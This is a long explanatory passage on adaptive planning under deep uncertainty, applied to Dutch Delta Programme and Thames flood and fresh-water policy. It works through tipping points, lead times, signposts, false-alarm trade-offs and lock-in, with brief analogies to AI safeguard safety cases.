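A government that waits until 2065 to consider its options can still choose large-scale dredging, but the delay has left it too little time to switch to small ships unless it pays shippers to scrap good vessels. To keep every option open, planners have to treat the earliest of these dates as the deadline. In the 2050s, however, they may not yet know whether the high-end scenario is happening, a problem researchers began to address in 2015.

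Planners may prefer to express the decision point as a condition they can measure, such as a sea level. If the sea rises by *r* metres a year, it will rise by *r* × *L* during the lead time, so they must decide while it is still at least that far below the tipping point. The earlier Maeslant example had a tipping point of 0.21 metres and a lead time of 20 years. If the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, the decision point is 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.13 metres. At 12 millimetres a year, it is 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03 metres, which means the decision was due before the barrier opened. Unlike the tipping point, the decision point depends on the rate of rise, because the sea rises further during the lead time when the rate is higher.

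The same calculation would apply to a safety case for an AI system. If a developer needs three months to replace a safeguard, it must decide to do so at least three months before attackers can defeat the old one. If it can instead withdraw the system within a day, it can wait until about a day before that point, although its customers may then lose a service they depend on.

### Lock-in and transfer costs

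In the Waas study, Haasnoot and colleagues assumed that the authorities could switch from small-scale dredging to any other measure at no extra cost. This may be optimistic, because after 75 years of dredging, factories and quays would have been built for large ships, and their owners would resist a change to small ones. Planners call it lock-in when an earlier choice makes later alternatives very expensive or impossible.

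Flood policy on the Waas is a clearer example. The authorities can raise the dikes or move them back to give the river more room. If they raise the dikes first, people may build on the protected land, and after some decades there may be no space left to move the dikes. The 2012 study therefore suggests making room for the river first and raising the dikes later if necessary, or at least reserving the land.

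A choice made for one purpose can lock in policy for another. As the sea rises, the IJsselmeer at its present level will no longer drain into it by gravity. The government could let the lake rise with the sea, or keep the present level and install large pumps. If it chooses the pumps, it also gives up the option of storing more fresh water by raising the lake, which an official responsible only for floods might not notice.

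Economists can express part of this as a transfer cost, the cost of moving from one policy to the next. It includes removing or altering what the first policy left behind. The appendix to the Waas study assumes that making room for the river on a large scale requires buying about 200 houses at 30,000 euros each, or 6 million euros in a project of 269 million. The authorities might instead raise the dikes and need the land 40 years later. If the number of houses there has quadrupled by then and their price has doubled, buying them will cost 48 million euros.

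Whether this affects today's decision depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the weight of future costs for each year of delay. At 3% a year, 48 million euros in 40 years count as about 15 million today. At 5%, they count as just under 7 million, hardly more than the cost of buying the 200 houses now. An evaluation that covers only the next 30 years omits the cost. The 2019 chapter reports that including transfer costs can make some pathways considerably less attractive, and that the result is sensitive to the discount rate and the timing of the tipping point. A planner who wanted to ignore lock-in could do so by choosing a high discount rate or a short evaluation period.

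Authorities can often avoid lock-in with modest measures taken early. In the 2013 example, they would not need to raise the level of the IJsselmeer substantially before about 2080, but they could restrict building around the lake now so that raising it remains possible. When a sluice is due for replacement, engineers could design the new one to work with a higher or lower lake level. The government could also fund research into salt-tolerant crops so that farmers have them if they need to switch. Because none of these measures improves the water supply today, a finance ministry is likely to cut them first.

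Planners may also want to switch policies before the current one fails. The 2019 chapter describes opportunity tipping points, at which an action becomes feasible or attractive, for instance because a pilot project has succeeded or its price has fallen. If small ships became much cheaper to run, the Waas authorities might adopt them while small-scale dredging still worked. Political support can also affect the timing, and Haasnoot and colleagues expected the public to support new water policies more readily in a dry year. They advised having the plans ready by then.

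### Robust decision making and real options

Robust decision making deals with deep uncertainty by starting from a single strategy. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) describes the method in four steps. First, analysts and the people concerned agree on the problem, the uncertainties and the candidate strategies. Second, the analysts simulate a strategy in many futures. Third, they use an algorithm to find the conditions under which it does badly. Fourth, they compare the strategies' strengths and weaknesses, then repeat the process with an improved strategy.

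The third step, called scenario discovery, resembles the search for a tipping point but can handle several conditions at once. Suppose that a strategy fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The algorithm might find that 180 futures combine a large fall in summer rain with large growth in cargo, and that the strategy fails in 150 of them. This combination covers 75% of the failures, and the strategy fails in 83% of the futures that fit it. Analysts want both figures to be high. If the first is low, they have missed many of the ways the strategy can fail, and if the second is low, a signpost based on the combination would often give a false alarm.

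Kwakkel and colleagues applied both robust decision making and pathways to the Waas and concluded that they complement each other. Robust decision making shows where a strategy is weak but gives little guidance on fixing it, while pathways provide a natural way to organise the fixes over time. Kwakkel and colleagues disagree with critics who therefore call robust decision making static, since analysts have used it to design plans with signposts and triggers. However, they add that the method doesn't make clear how to choose trigger values.

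Real options analysis estimates the monetary value of flexibility. In the housing example, suppose the authorities could keep the land clear for 4 million euros today. If they later needed it, they would buy only the original 200 houses, which at the doubled price would cost 12 million euros instead of 48 million. At a 3% discount rate, saving 36 million in 40 years is worth about 11 million now. Reserving the land is therefore worthwhile if the probability of needing it is above about 36% (4 ÷ 11).

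The calculation requires a probability, which planners lack under deep uncertainty. According to Resilience Challenge's *Enabling Adaptation* (2021), a New Zealand report on economic methods, almost all published real options analyses of sea-level rise rely on probabilities that the user has to assume. The 2019 chapter says existing applications also ignore how one decision limits the next. Planners can still use the break-even figure, because they only have to agree on whether the chance of needing the land is above or below 36%. People who disagree about the exact probability may well agree on that.

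## 2015–2019: choosing signals that arrive in time

The authorities on the Waas might have to choose between dredging and small ships in the 2050s, before knowing whether the high-end climate scenario was happening. A decision point helps planners only if some signpost changes noticeably before they reach it. Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups tested which signposts would change early enough, and found that the indicators policymakers care about most were often among the slowest.

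### Why floods give a late signal

Flood damage is hard to use as a signal, even though the policy is meant to prevent it, because damaging floods are rare and one more or fewer in a decade may be luck. Ceres, Forest and Keller (2017) worked out how long an observer in New York would need to notice a large change in extreme surges, in *Understanding the detectability of potential changes to the 100-year peak storm surge*.

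Researchers used water levels measured at the southern tip of Manhattan from 1924 to 2014. After removing the tides and the average sea level, they took the highest surge of each year and estimated a 1% chance each year of a surge above 2.62 metres. Even with ninety years of data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 3.7 metres. They then simulated 100,000 futures for each of several ways in which storms might change. In all of these, the "100-year surge" grew by 1 metre per century. They estimated it again every ten simulated years and counted a detection when the estimate was higher than in 95% of futures without change. Even with the fastest of four statistical methods, 90 to 120 years passed before half of the futures produced a detection. Many early detections disappeared in later decades.

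The delay comes mostly from the scatter between years, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the sea rises by *r* = 4 millimetres a year, the global average for 2009 to 2018 in an advisory report of the Delta Programme (2019). An observer records one value a year for *n* years and fits a straight line. If the values scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ, the error in the estimated slope is about σ√12 / n^1.5. In a sea that wasn't rising, only 5% of estimated slopes would exceed 1.645 times this error, so the observer treats anything steeper as a signal. Half of all observers will have a signal after

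n = (12 × 1.645² × σ² / r²)^(1/3) years.

The yearly average sea level and the highest water level of the year contain the same rise, but the highest level varies far more from year to year. For the average, σ might be 3 centimetres, and the observer needs 12 years to detect the rise. For the highest level, σ is about 39 centimetres under the storm assumption used earlier for the Maeslant barrier, and the observer needs 68 years.

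### Early signposts and persuasive ones

Environment signposts, such as sea level, usually change before performance signposts, such as flood damage. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, explain that environment signposts come earlier in a chain of cause and effect. A warmer climate alters river flows, which alter the chance of a flood, and the damage from a flood also depends on what people have built. Each step adds influences that can hide the trend. Performance signposts are more persuasive because they concern the objective itself and because some authority is already responsible for that objective.

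Planners can often find a better signpost by looking earlier in the chain of events. The Dutch list includes both closures of the Maeslant barrier and the alarms that warn of a possible closure. The alarms are more frequent, so they should show a trend sooner. The list includes global average sea level alongside projections for the Dutch coast for a similar reason. Planners may also want signposts for a plan's side effects, or for opportunities such as scheduled maintenance that would make an improvement cheaper.

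Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management*, measured how much earlier a better signpost could give a signal on the Rhine. They shuffled weather records from 1961 to 1995 into twenty artificial 100-year series. They then made altered copies in which the climate gradually changed according to one of two KNMI scenarios, and used a river basin model to convert all the series into river flows. A signpost gave a signal when its value in an altered series fell outside the range of the twenty unaltered ones. The table shows the results for the more severe scenario, in series beginning in 2001.

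| Signpost on the Rhine | Half of the series give a signal by | All series give a signal by |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days a year with a flow below 1,200 m³ per second | 2029 | 2050 |
| How often the national drought committee is active | 2065 | 2079 |
| Low flow expected once in 10 years | 2078 | 2096 |
| Peak flow expected once in 10 years | 2050 | not by 2100 |
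| Average flow, December to March | not by 2100 | not by 2100 |

The average summer flow gives a signal about 40 years earlier than the drought committee's activity does, although officials would probably find the committee's activity more persuasive. Averaging doesn't always help, since the average winter flow gives no signal in most of the series. Another problem with the once-in-10-years low flow is that its signal can appear and then vanish.

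The earliest signals, which appear by 2003 for several signposts, mean little because the altered series are copies of the unaltered ones. The driest copy leaves the range as soon as the scenario makes it slightly drier. A more serious limitation is that under the milder scenario, none of the low-flow signposts gave a signal in even half of the series by 2100, so planners who see no signal can't conclude that the climate is stable.

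The same researchers also ran workshops in which they revealed a century of river flows step by step to students, water professionals and policymakers. Almost nobody wanted to act on the flows up to 2050. When two extreme peaks appeared in the next 25 years, everybody wanted to act immediately, and in some sessions participants saw a trend that they attributed to climate change, although the series contained no climate change. In a simulation game with analysts from the Delta Programme, the climate did change, but the first 50 years brought no severe flood and one analyst concluded that nothing was happening. Performance signposts apparently persuade people even when they are misleading. These were games, but when Haasnoot and Middelkoop reviewed real Dutch water policy, they found much the same habit of responding to floods and droughts after they happened.

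### Criteria for a useful signal

The Delta Programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water, the economy and society to watch for developments that might require a change of plan. The 2018 framework grew out of this work and is for what Haasnoot and colleagues call anticipatory monitoring. This means monitoring to determine whether and when the next policy will be needed, rather than evaluating whether the authorities carried out the last policy and whether it worked, as is usual.

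The framework judges signposts and their trigger values by five criteria, including measurability, timeliness and reliability. Measurability means that someone can observe them. Nobody can observe flood risk directly, because it involves a probability, so planners have to monitor several things that contribute to it. Timeliness means that the signal comes before the decision point, with enough time left to prepare and carry out the next policy. Reliability means a low chance of false alarms and missed signals.

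The other two criteria concern the people who receive the signal. Convincibility means they will believe it, which is more likely if they trust the source and the signal matches what they already see. Institutional connectivity means the signal fits how the responsible organisations make decisions. An accurate measurement of summer river flow is useless if it goes to an office that can't order more water storage. Under the framework, the process should also be legitimate, meaning planners have considered the interests of those affected.

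Few signposts satisfy all five criteria, so the design procedure ends with a combination:

1. Identify the plan's main decisions, tipping points and critical assumptions. Dutch planners assume, for example, that the Rhine can't bring more than 18,000 cubic metres per second into the country, because a larger flow would flood Germany first.
2. List the developments that could bring a decision forward or make an assumption false. Higher dikes in Germany, for instance, could let more water through. To avoid thinking only about the climate, planners fill in a table that also covers the economy, new knowledge and changes in what people want.
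3. Choose signposts for these developments. Raw measurements often need processing first, as when planners average the daily river flow over a summer.
4. Test whether each signpost would give a timely and reliable signal, using expert judgement or statistics.
5. Select a combination that the users also find convincing.

The first three steps are close to Assumption-Based Planning, and the statistical test in step 4 is the main addition.

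In step 5, the Dutch planners began with two long lists of signposts, one for floods and one for fresh water. The people they consulted wanted an overview and a reason for each choice, so the planners merged the lists and separated what users need to know from what only helps analysts interpret it. Some doubted that the programme needed a signal system, since it already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. But a fixed schedule still has a drawback, because a signal may arrive just after a review.

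### When the Dutch signals would come

For step 4, the Dutch analysts tested three signposts on artificial series like those of 2015, with and without warming of 4°C by 2100. They used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to rank above those in another. Because the test uses ranks, a single extreme year has limited influence. They looked for the date at which half of the series would give a signal at the 5% significance level.

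Sea level would probably give the first signal, on average between 2018 and 2035. The yearly maximum precipitation deficit, which measures how far rainfall falls short of evaporation, would give one between about 2025 and 2035, which might lead the authorities to reconsider how much fresh water they can let into the western Netherlands. The average summer river flow would give a signal between about 2035 and 2045 and could prompt them to store more water. Whether these dates are early enough depends on the tipping point and the lead time in each case.

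The date for summer flow is at least a decade later than the 2015 study's date of 2024. The two studies used different tests, which probably explains much of the gap. A planner with a lead time of 20 years can't ignore a gap that large, and it is a reason to treat the date of a signal as a rough estimate even for a given scenario.

If conditions were not changing, a result significant at the 5% level would still occur 5% of the time. Haasnoot and colleagues mistakenly describe such a result as a 95% probability that conditions are changing. Suppose planners test 100 signposts, of which 10 are really changing, and the test detects half of those. They will get 5 correct signals and about 4.5 false ones from the other 90, so the probability that a given signal is real is a little over 50%.

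### False alarms and missed signals

A planner can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but must then wait longer and may miss the decision point. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by strength so that planners don't need a single standard. A signal is strong if its significance level is below 5%, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak between 15% and 25%. The next table applies these limits to the earlier example, with the sea rising 4 millimetres a year.

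| Grade of signal | Limit | Yearly average sea level | Highest level of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 25% | 7 years | 37 years |
| Moderate | 15% | 9 years | 50 years |
| Strong | 5% | 12 years | 68 years |

Accepting a weak signal instead of a strong one saves five years when the signpost is the average and 31 years when it is the highest yearly level. But a weak signal from the highest yearly level still comes 25 years after a strong signal from the average, so choosing the better signpost gains more time than lowering the standard of evidence.

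Weak signals are also often wrong. If planners monitor twenty independent signposts and nothing is changing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when each is tested at the 5% significance level and 99.7% at the 25% level. Repeating the tests every year adds more false alarms. Planners can reduce them by requiring several signposts to agree, but they must allow for signposts that move together, such as two river gauges a kilometre apart, which provide little more evidence than one.

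How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the signal sets in motion. Let *F* be the cost of acting when nothing has changed, and *M* the extra loss from failing to act when something has. If *p* is the probability that the change is real, acting needlessly has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and failing to act one of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M).

If a study costs 1 million euros and could prevent a delay that would cost 99 million, it is worth starting even when the probability of a real change is only 1%. If needless construction would cost as much as a missed signal, that probability should be above 50% before construction starts. This supports the 2018 framework's advice to begin research and preparation on weak signals but require stronger ones for large investments. The framework makes an exception where construction takes 20 to 30 years and waiting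 has become too dangerous. Some decisions may even have to be made before any signal appears, because the lead time is so long and the harm from being late so great.

As with the reserved land on the Waas, planners who can't calculate *p* may still agree on whether it is above or below the required value.

### A trigger for the Afsluitdijk

In 2019, researchers in the Netherlands applied this trade-off to the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam between the IJsselmeer and the Wadden Sea. The dam should fail no more than once in 10,000 years. The researchers imagined that around 2050 the government would raise the dam if the yearly probability of failure had grown to 1 in 5,000. If it had fallen to 1 in 12,000, the government could remove part of the dam's outer layer to make more room for nature.

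The risk could grow because the sea rises faster or storms become stronger. The researchers calculated how often each of two signposts would give a false alarm or miss the change. The rate of sea-level rise over the previous ten years detected a faster rise almost without error, but it could hardly distinguish stronger storms from present conditions. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, detected both changes fairly well. An environment signpost can be early and precise but miss a danger with another cause. A planner who doesn't know which cause will matter may prefer a noisier signpost that responds to both.

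To choose the trigger value, the researchers put the cost of raising the dam needlessly at 380 million euros and the extra expected damage from missing the change at 320 million. The total expected cost of errors was lowest when the trigger for the averaged yearly maximum was between 2.3 and 2.6 metres. The formula above gives a required probability of 54% (380 ÷ 700). However, the comparison counts the 380 million only when the work proves unnecessary. When the work is necessary, the government still pays 380 million to avoid 320 million of expected damage, so the safety standard or some loss omitted from these figures must justify raising the dam.

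The same signpost couldn't reliably show that the dam had become safer than required. A simplified calculation suggests that the change in water levels was too small to distinguish reliably from normal variation. Under the storm assumption used for the Maeslant barrier, the standard deviation is 39 centimetres for the highest yearly levels but only about 9 for a 20-year average. Doubling the probability of failure corresponds to a shift of 21 centimetres. A trigger set halfway between the old and new averages would give a false alarm 11% of the time and miss the change equally often. A fall in the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000 corresponds to a shift of less than 6 centimetres, and each error rate would rise to 38%.

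The researchers added four neighbouring gauges, which reduces the errors from 38% to 24% in the simplified calculation, where all five gauges are independent. The real gain would be smaller because one storm raises the water at all five, a correlation the researchers acknowledge ignoring. Reliable detection can still be late. At 4 millimetres a year, the sea needs 53 years to rise the 21 centimetres that the signpost can detect.

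### Counting smaller floods

In 2018, researchers in New Zealand looked for an earlier signal by counting smaller floods. They set the tipping point at five occurrences in ten years of a water level that the sea now has a 1% chance of reaching in a given year. The trigger for changing policy was five occurrences in ten years of a lower level, which now has a 5% yearly chance. The early warning used an even lower level, with an 18% yearly chance today. A community could monitor all three with one tide gauge, and residents would probably find a count of floods easier to believe than a statistical trend.

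For six places in New Zealand and three scenarios of sea-level rise, the ten-year period containing the early warning would begin at a median date of 2030. The median was 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the tipping point, so the dates were in the intended order. The researchers had 80% confidence that the warning would precede the tipping point, but only 50% confidence that the trigger would.

Even at the median dates, planners have less time than it seems, because each date marks the start of a ten-year period and a planner who counts floods must wait for the fifth. If the fifth flood comes towards the end of the period that began in 2043, only a year or two remains before the period of harmful flooding begins. A town that needs a decade to move houses would have to start at the early warning.

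The method also needs adjusting to each coast. Suppose storm levels become ten times as rare with every *x* centimetres of height. A level with a present yearly chance of *q* will then occur five times in ten years once the sea has risen by *x* × log₁₀(0.5 ÷ *q*) centimetres. The table shows the result for three values of *x* if the sea rises 4 millimetres a year.

| Extra height at which storm levels are ten times as rare | Rise until early warning | Rise until trigger | Rise until tipping point | Time from trigger to tipping point |
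|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 2 cm | 5 cm | 8 cm | 9 years |
| 20 cm | 9 cm | 20 cm | 34 cm | 35 years |
| 70 cm | 31 cm | 70 cm | 119 cm | 122 years |

On coasts where tides account for most of the high water, extreme levels are only slightly higher than ordinary ones. The New Zealand researchers found that their triggers left too little time on two such coasts, Cabo San Lucas in Mexico and Zanzibar. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storms can raise the water far above normal, the sea was unlikely to reach the tipping point before 2200. The researchers suggested different trigger levels and counts for each kind of coast, and wanted social and economic signals as well, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

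Counting small events helps anticipate large ones only if both share a cause. A higher sea level, for example, makes both small and large floods more frequent. An AI developer might count minor breaches of its safeguards to anticipate serious ones, but this would fail if serious attackers used different methods.

### Trends without thresholds

The Dutch programme defined most of its signals as an observed trend or a change in frequency, without a numerical threshold, and it set no required significance level. Haasnoot and colleagues explain that the programme focused on finding signposts that would show a trend early, and that critical values are hard to define for qualitative signposts such as new research or a change in what the public will accept.

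This approach lets experts report a worrying development before it reaches any particular number, and they don't have to defend a number that new research may soon make obsolete. Because they can use their judgement, they may also notice something the plan left out. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that monitoring only what a plan mentions can make people miss other developments, and recommend looking for possible changes as well as probable ones. According to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group* page, the programme has since added members from the national institutes for social research and public health, after an external evaluation.

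But planners can't tell from a trend alone when to act. The sea has been rising for a long time, and they need to know whether it is rising fast enough to bring a decision forward. If the plan sets no threshold, somebody has to judge this after the evidence arrives, as with the European Union's clause about new facts. Such a signal may lead only to more research, as the programme's first warning about faster sea-level rise did. A trend without a threshold could trigger reassessment of a safety case only if the rules also named someone to decide whether the trend exists.

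### Who monitors, and for whom

Planners may also avoid numbers because numbers are politically inconvenient. In *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) studied the fresh water plan for the IJsselmeer. In early 2014 they interviewed six people from the national water authority, the Delta Programme, two regional water authorities, a nature organisation and a farming organisation. The interviewees easily listed assumptions that could fail but found it much harder to turn them into signposts with trigger values.

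The resulting list had ten entries, several of them vague. A regional water authority proposed acting when the lake "frequently" supplied less water than the region required. Somebody would first have to define "frequently" and decide how much water the region was entitled to. The few precise values were either political agreements, such as a reserve of 20 centimetres of water in the lake, or demands from interest groups. The nature organisation wanted no decline in species, and warned that by the time anyone noticed a decline, it would already be too late.

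Hermans and colleagues separate technical signposts from political ones. A technical signpost tests an assumption, such as how much climate change a measure can cope with, and scientists can set its trigger value after enough study. A political signpost reflects what people will accept, such as the number of dry summers that farmers must endure. Elected politicians and public agencies have to set its trigger value, and they may prefer to leave it vague to keep room to negotiate. They are more tempted to do so when the problem seems distant, as it usually does in a plan that runs to 2100.

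The people who hold the information often don't make the decisions. The national government would decide whether to raise the lake further, but regional authorities, farmers and nature wardens see the effects first. They also pay for much of the measuring, and may do it badly if they get nothing useful in return. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend working out the costs and benefits of monitoring for each participant. The 2018 framework adopted part of this idea by naming who should follow each signpost. For example, the Signal Group follows global sea level, while regional parts of the programme follow barrier closures and the volume of sand added to the coast.

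People also adjust their behaviour to thresholds. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for replacing equipment above a certain price. Maintenance engineers got around the rule by ordering the parts separately, which was quicker but cost more. Anyone who checked only the large orders would have thought the policy was working. Monitoring therefore has to include the experience of the people who carry out a plan, even if it is harder to tabulate.

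The IJsselmeer list also lacked interim expected values, giving only final trigger values. If a nature organisation specifies that a habitat must not decline, but nobody has recorded how the habitat should develop in the meantime, the authorities have nothing to compare measurements with until the limit has been passed.

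## 2010–2026: how adaptive plans have worked in practice

An adaptive plan is useful only if monitoring eventually leads somebody to change it. The Dutch Delta Programme and the British plan for the Thames Estuary have both run for more than a decade, which is long enough to check whether this happens. Authorities in both countries have brought work forward, and did so during scheduled reviews. Officials and interest groups around the IJsselmeer could list what might go wrong with their plan, but few quantified those risks.

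### The Delta Programme

In 2007 the Dutch government asked a committee how to manage the coast. The committee allowed for up to 1.3 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 and advised the government to start preparing quickly, because the work could take decades. The Delta Programme followed in 2010. Its planners lowered the upper limit to 0.85 metres, later raised it to 1 metre, and relied on being able to adapt if the sea rose faster.

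A politically independent commissioner leads the programme. Each year the commissioner proposes measures for flood protection, fresh water and land use, and the Water Act requires the minister to send the proposal to parliament (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026*, 2025). The proposal of September 2014 contained 14 pathways running to 2100. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (2017) that the government set aside 17 billion euros for the years up to 2028. Peter Glas, then the commissioner, told Dutch Water Sector (2021) that the programme reviews its planned measures every year and its strategies every six years. An expert who sees a worrying signal therefore knows when the authorities will next reconsider the plan, and a fund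 exists to pay for changes.

According to the Delta Programme, the commissioner doesn't think the fund will cover the necessary work, mainly because more dikes need upgrading than expected. In a rough analysis reported by Bloemen and colleagues, climate change and sinking land accounted for about 40% of the case for investing in flood protection. Overdue maintenance and outdated standards accounted for the other 60%, so planners who monitored only the climate would have missed most of the work.

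People involved in the programme generally liked the approach. Of the 645 visitors who filled in a questionnaire at a 2013 congress, 72% agreed that the programme successfully connected short-term decisions with long-term objectives. Only 47% judged the use of pathways positively, and 15% felt unable to judge it. In a separate survey, the people who drew up the strategies said tipping points were among the hardest parts to work out. Bloemen and colleagues worked on the programmes they describe, and planners' satisfaction with a plan doesn't prove that it works. A formal evaluation in 2016 concluded that it was too early to tell whether adaptability would help once the authorities began carrying out the strategies.

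### A warning about Antarctic ice

In 2017 the programme's Signal Group warned that the sea might rise faster than the plan allowed for, because new research suggested that Antarctica could lose ice much more quickly than scientists had assumed. Measurements along the Dutch coast did not show sea level rise accelerating. The programme responded to the warning by commissioning research.

In 2020, Dutch researchers published an analysis of what rapid ice loss would mean for the coastal strategy. In their two scenarios, the sea would rise by a median of 1.1 metres by 2100 with moderate warming and 1.95 metres with high warming. The researchers treated both as unlikely but plausible, since scientists disagreed about how probable such a rise was.

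At 1 metre of sea-level rise, the Maeslant barrier would close about three times a year instead of once in 15 years. The simplified formula used earlier for this barrier gives 2.7 closures a year. At 1.5 metres, the researchers found 30 closures a year, about twice as many as the formula gives, and ships could not reach Rotterdam's inner port during many weeks of the storm season. The Eastern Scheldt barrier in the southwest, designed to close once a year, would close 45 times a year at 1 metre and almost permanently at 1.3 metres.

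The Dutch add about 12 million cubic metres of sand to their coast each year. The researchers also estimated that the coast would need three to four times as much if the sea rose 10 millimetres a year, and 20 times as much at 60 millimetres a year, a rate that the high-warming scenario reaches by the end of the century. It is unclear whether the North Sea floor holds enough extractable sand.

To estimate when the Maeslant barrier would need a successor, the researchers assumed that the port would accept at most one closure a year, a looser objective than the original one or two closures in ten years. The barrier would reach this limit around 2075 at the earliest in the programme's own scenarios, and around 2060 with rapid ice loss and high warming. Large barriers around the world have had lead times of 20 to 40 years, which gives the following decision points.

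| Lead time of a new barrier | Decision point if the limit comes in 2075 | Decision point if the limit comes in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2055 | 2040 |
| 30 years | 2045 | 2030 |
| 40 years | 2035 | 2020 |

The researchers assumed about 30 years, so the government might have to decide by 2030. Tide gauges will not help much by then, because the sea rises almost equally fast in all these scenarios until about 2050. The government would have to choose a structure meant to last 100 to 200 years about two decades before it could tell from sea level which scenario it was in. It can monitor the ice sheet instead, but the science it would rely on is disputed.

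The 2020 researchers also found that the choice of scenario could make a large difference to which option was best. The developers of pathways had expected a faster rise to change only the dates of the tipping points, and a study for the Thames had found that the choice of scenario made little difference to the best option. In the 2020 example, sea-level rise accelerates and engineers adapt in steps of half a metre. The first measure lasts 65 years, the second about 20 and the third about 10. If each takes 30 years to prepare, engineers would have to start on the third ten years before finishing the second. It may then be better to skip the small steps. For example, under a fast rise, letting the water get higher before closing the Maeslant barrier might gain too little time to justify raising the dikes behind it. Later projections lengthened the shortest lifetime from about 10 years to 25,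 which is still less than the 30 years of preparation.

### From the warning to the 2026 review

The Dutch ministry continued the research for another six years. The programme was due to finish in 2026, according to *Eindrapport Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026) by ENW, a network of flood safety experts that advises the ministry.

The research programme expressed many of its results as amounts of sea level rise. For example, the Dutch would depend entirely on pumps to drain surplus water at IJmuiden, west of Amsterdam, once the sea had risen 0.4 metres. The same would be true at the Afsluitdijk from 0.8 to 1 metre, and at two places in the southwest from about 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The government told parliament that new climate scenarios would not affect these findings and would change only the estimates of when the sea might reach each level. Planners had hoped for this advantage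 when they began calculating tipping points in the 2000s.

The programme's researchers also put the expected problems in chronological order, with measures that could extend or replace the present strategy. ENW's *Advies aan DGWB inzake tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026) called this a valuable way to organise the knowledge. ENW's experts noted that the researchers didn't yet intend it to direct policy, but thought it could become a stronger basis for adaptive decisions.

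The second six-yearly review of the Delta Programme began in mid-2023, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a statement by the regional water authority HHNK. Co Verdaas, the current commissioner, gave the results to the minister on 7 September 2026. Preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier must start now because the climate is changing faster than expected, according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026). The government would also have to work towards a decision about the open connection between the rivers and the sea, with far-reaching consequences for the port of Rotterdam. The commissioner also wants to reserve land soon for wider rivers and to spend billions of euros on pumps, first at IJmuiden and later at the Afsluitdijk, which will need them at a higher sea level.

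Nine years passed between the Signal Group's warning and the advice to start preparing. If the barrier reaches its limit in 2060 and replacing it takes 30 years, the government still has about four years to decide, but if replacing it takes 40 years, the decision is already six years late. In 2017 nobody had specified what the government should have to do in response to such a warning. If the delay proves harmless, it will be only because the barrier still had decades of useful life. The warning probably helped bring about the change, though other evidence of a changing climate had also accumulated by 2026.

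The commissioner can recommend measures, but the government has to pay for them. According to DutchNews (2026), Verdaas said that annual spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation would have to rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over 11 billion euros, to at least 2%. According to Deltaprogramma, the new plan includes one agenda for preparing decisions that are not yet necessary or possible, and another for the research those decisions need. A third is meant to ensure that national and local authorities build the agreements into their own policies.

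The Signal Group has since become more systematic. Its *Advies Signaalgroep 2024* (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024) presents five signals, each with a short explanation and supporting documents. The group now plans several years ahead and can invite outsiders to write or review its work. It has also permanently extended its remit beyond the natural sciences, which should help it notice developments such as changes in the risks people will accept.

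### Fresh water

Dutch planners have made less progress with fresh water. Bloemen and colleagues reported in 2017 that the planners had tried to work out when they would need the next set of measures, but paused because the policy objectives were too imprecise. They therefore had no tipping point from which to set a decision point. The plan published in September 2026 still lists setting objectives for water availability as a task, according to Deltaprogramma.

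The authorities have gone ahead with many measures anyway, often late. Spending on the first set reached 513 million euros, 40% more than the budget of 365 million, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about freshwater* (2026). Almost three quarters of the measures examined from that set ran late, according to the court's Dutch summary, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026). A decree on the water level of the IJsselmeer came five years late. Equipment for continuously measuring the flow along one branch of the Rhine was four years late, so the delays affected monitoring as well as construction. The auditors found this worrying because the minister had regarded these measures as the easy ones, and many were planned before the programme adopted them. The second set, for 2022 to 2026, has also fallen behind.

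Because of such delays, a calculated decision point can come too late. If planners allow 10 years for a measure that takes 15, and decide at the last moment, the country will spend five years below its objective even though everyone followed the plan. Planners would do better to take lead times from the record of similar projects than from official schedules. They could also add a margin, but they would then have to decide earlier, on weaker signals.

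The measures that the authorities did complete seem to have helped. The Netherlands had an exceptional drought in 2026, after those of 2018 and 2022. By its own assessment, Deltaprogramma found that the problems would have been considerably worse without recent measures such as water buffers and winding streams. Half of the country depends on the IJsselmeer when no rain falls, and less and less water flows into the lake during dry periods. The commissioner now recommends changing the lake's level in steps so that it can supply more water. The 2013 pathways study had already proposed this kind of measure for the IJsselmeer.

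### The Thames Estuary

London relies on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in use since the 1980s, and on walls and embankments along the river. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood protection in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. Bloemen and colleagues describe the plan as one of the first large infrastructure projects to account for deep uncertainty about the climate throughout the planning.

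The planners looked for the water levels at which existing defences would no longer be adequate. They grouped possible measures into packages, each suited to a certain rise in water level, and joined the packages into pathways that could cope with a rise of up to 2.7 metres by 2100. On the preferred pathway, the agency would modify the Thames Barrier in stages and use local measures against floods from rain and rivers. Assuming 90 centimetres of rise by 2100, it might need a new barrier by 2070. The planners expected adaptation to reach its limits if the sea rose more than 5 metres.

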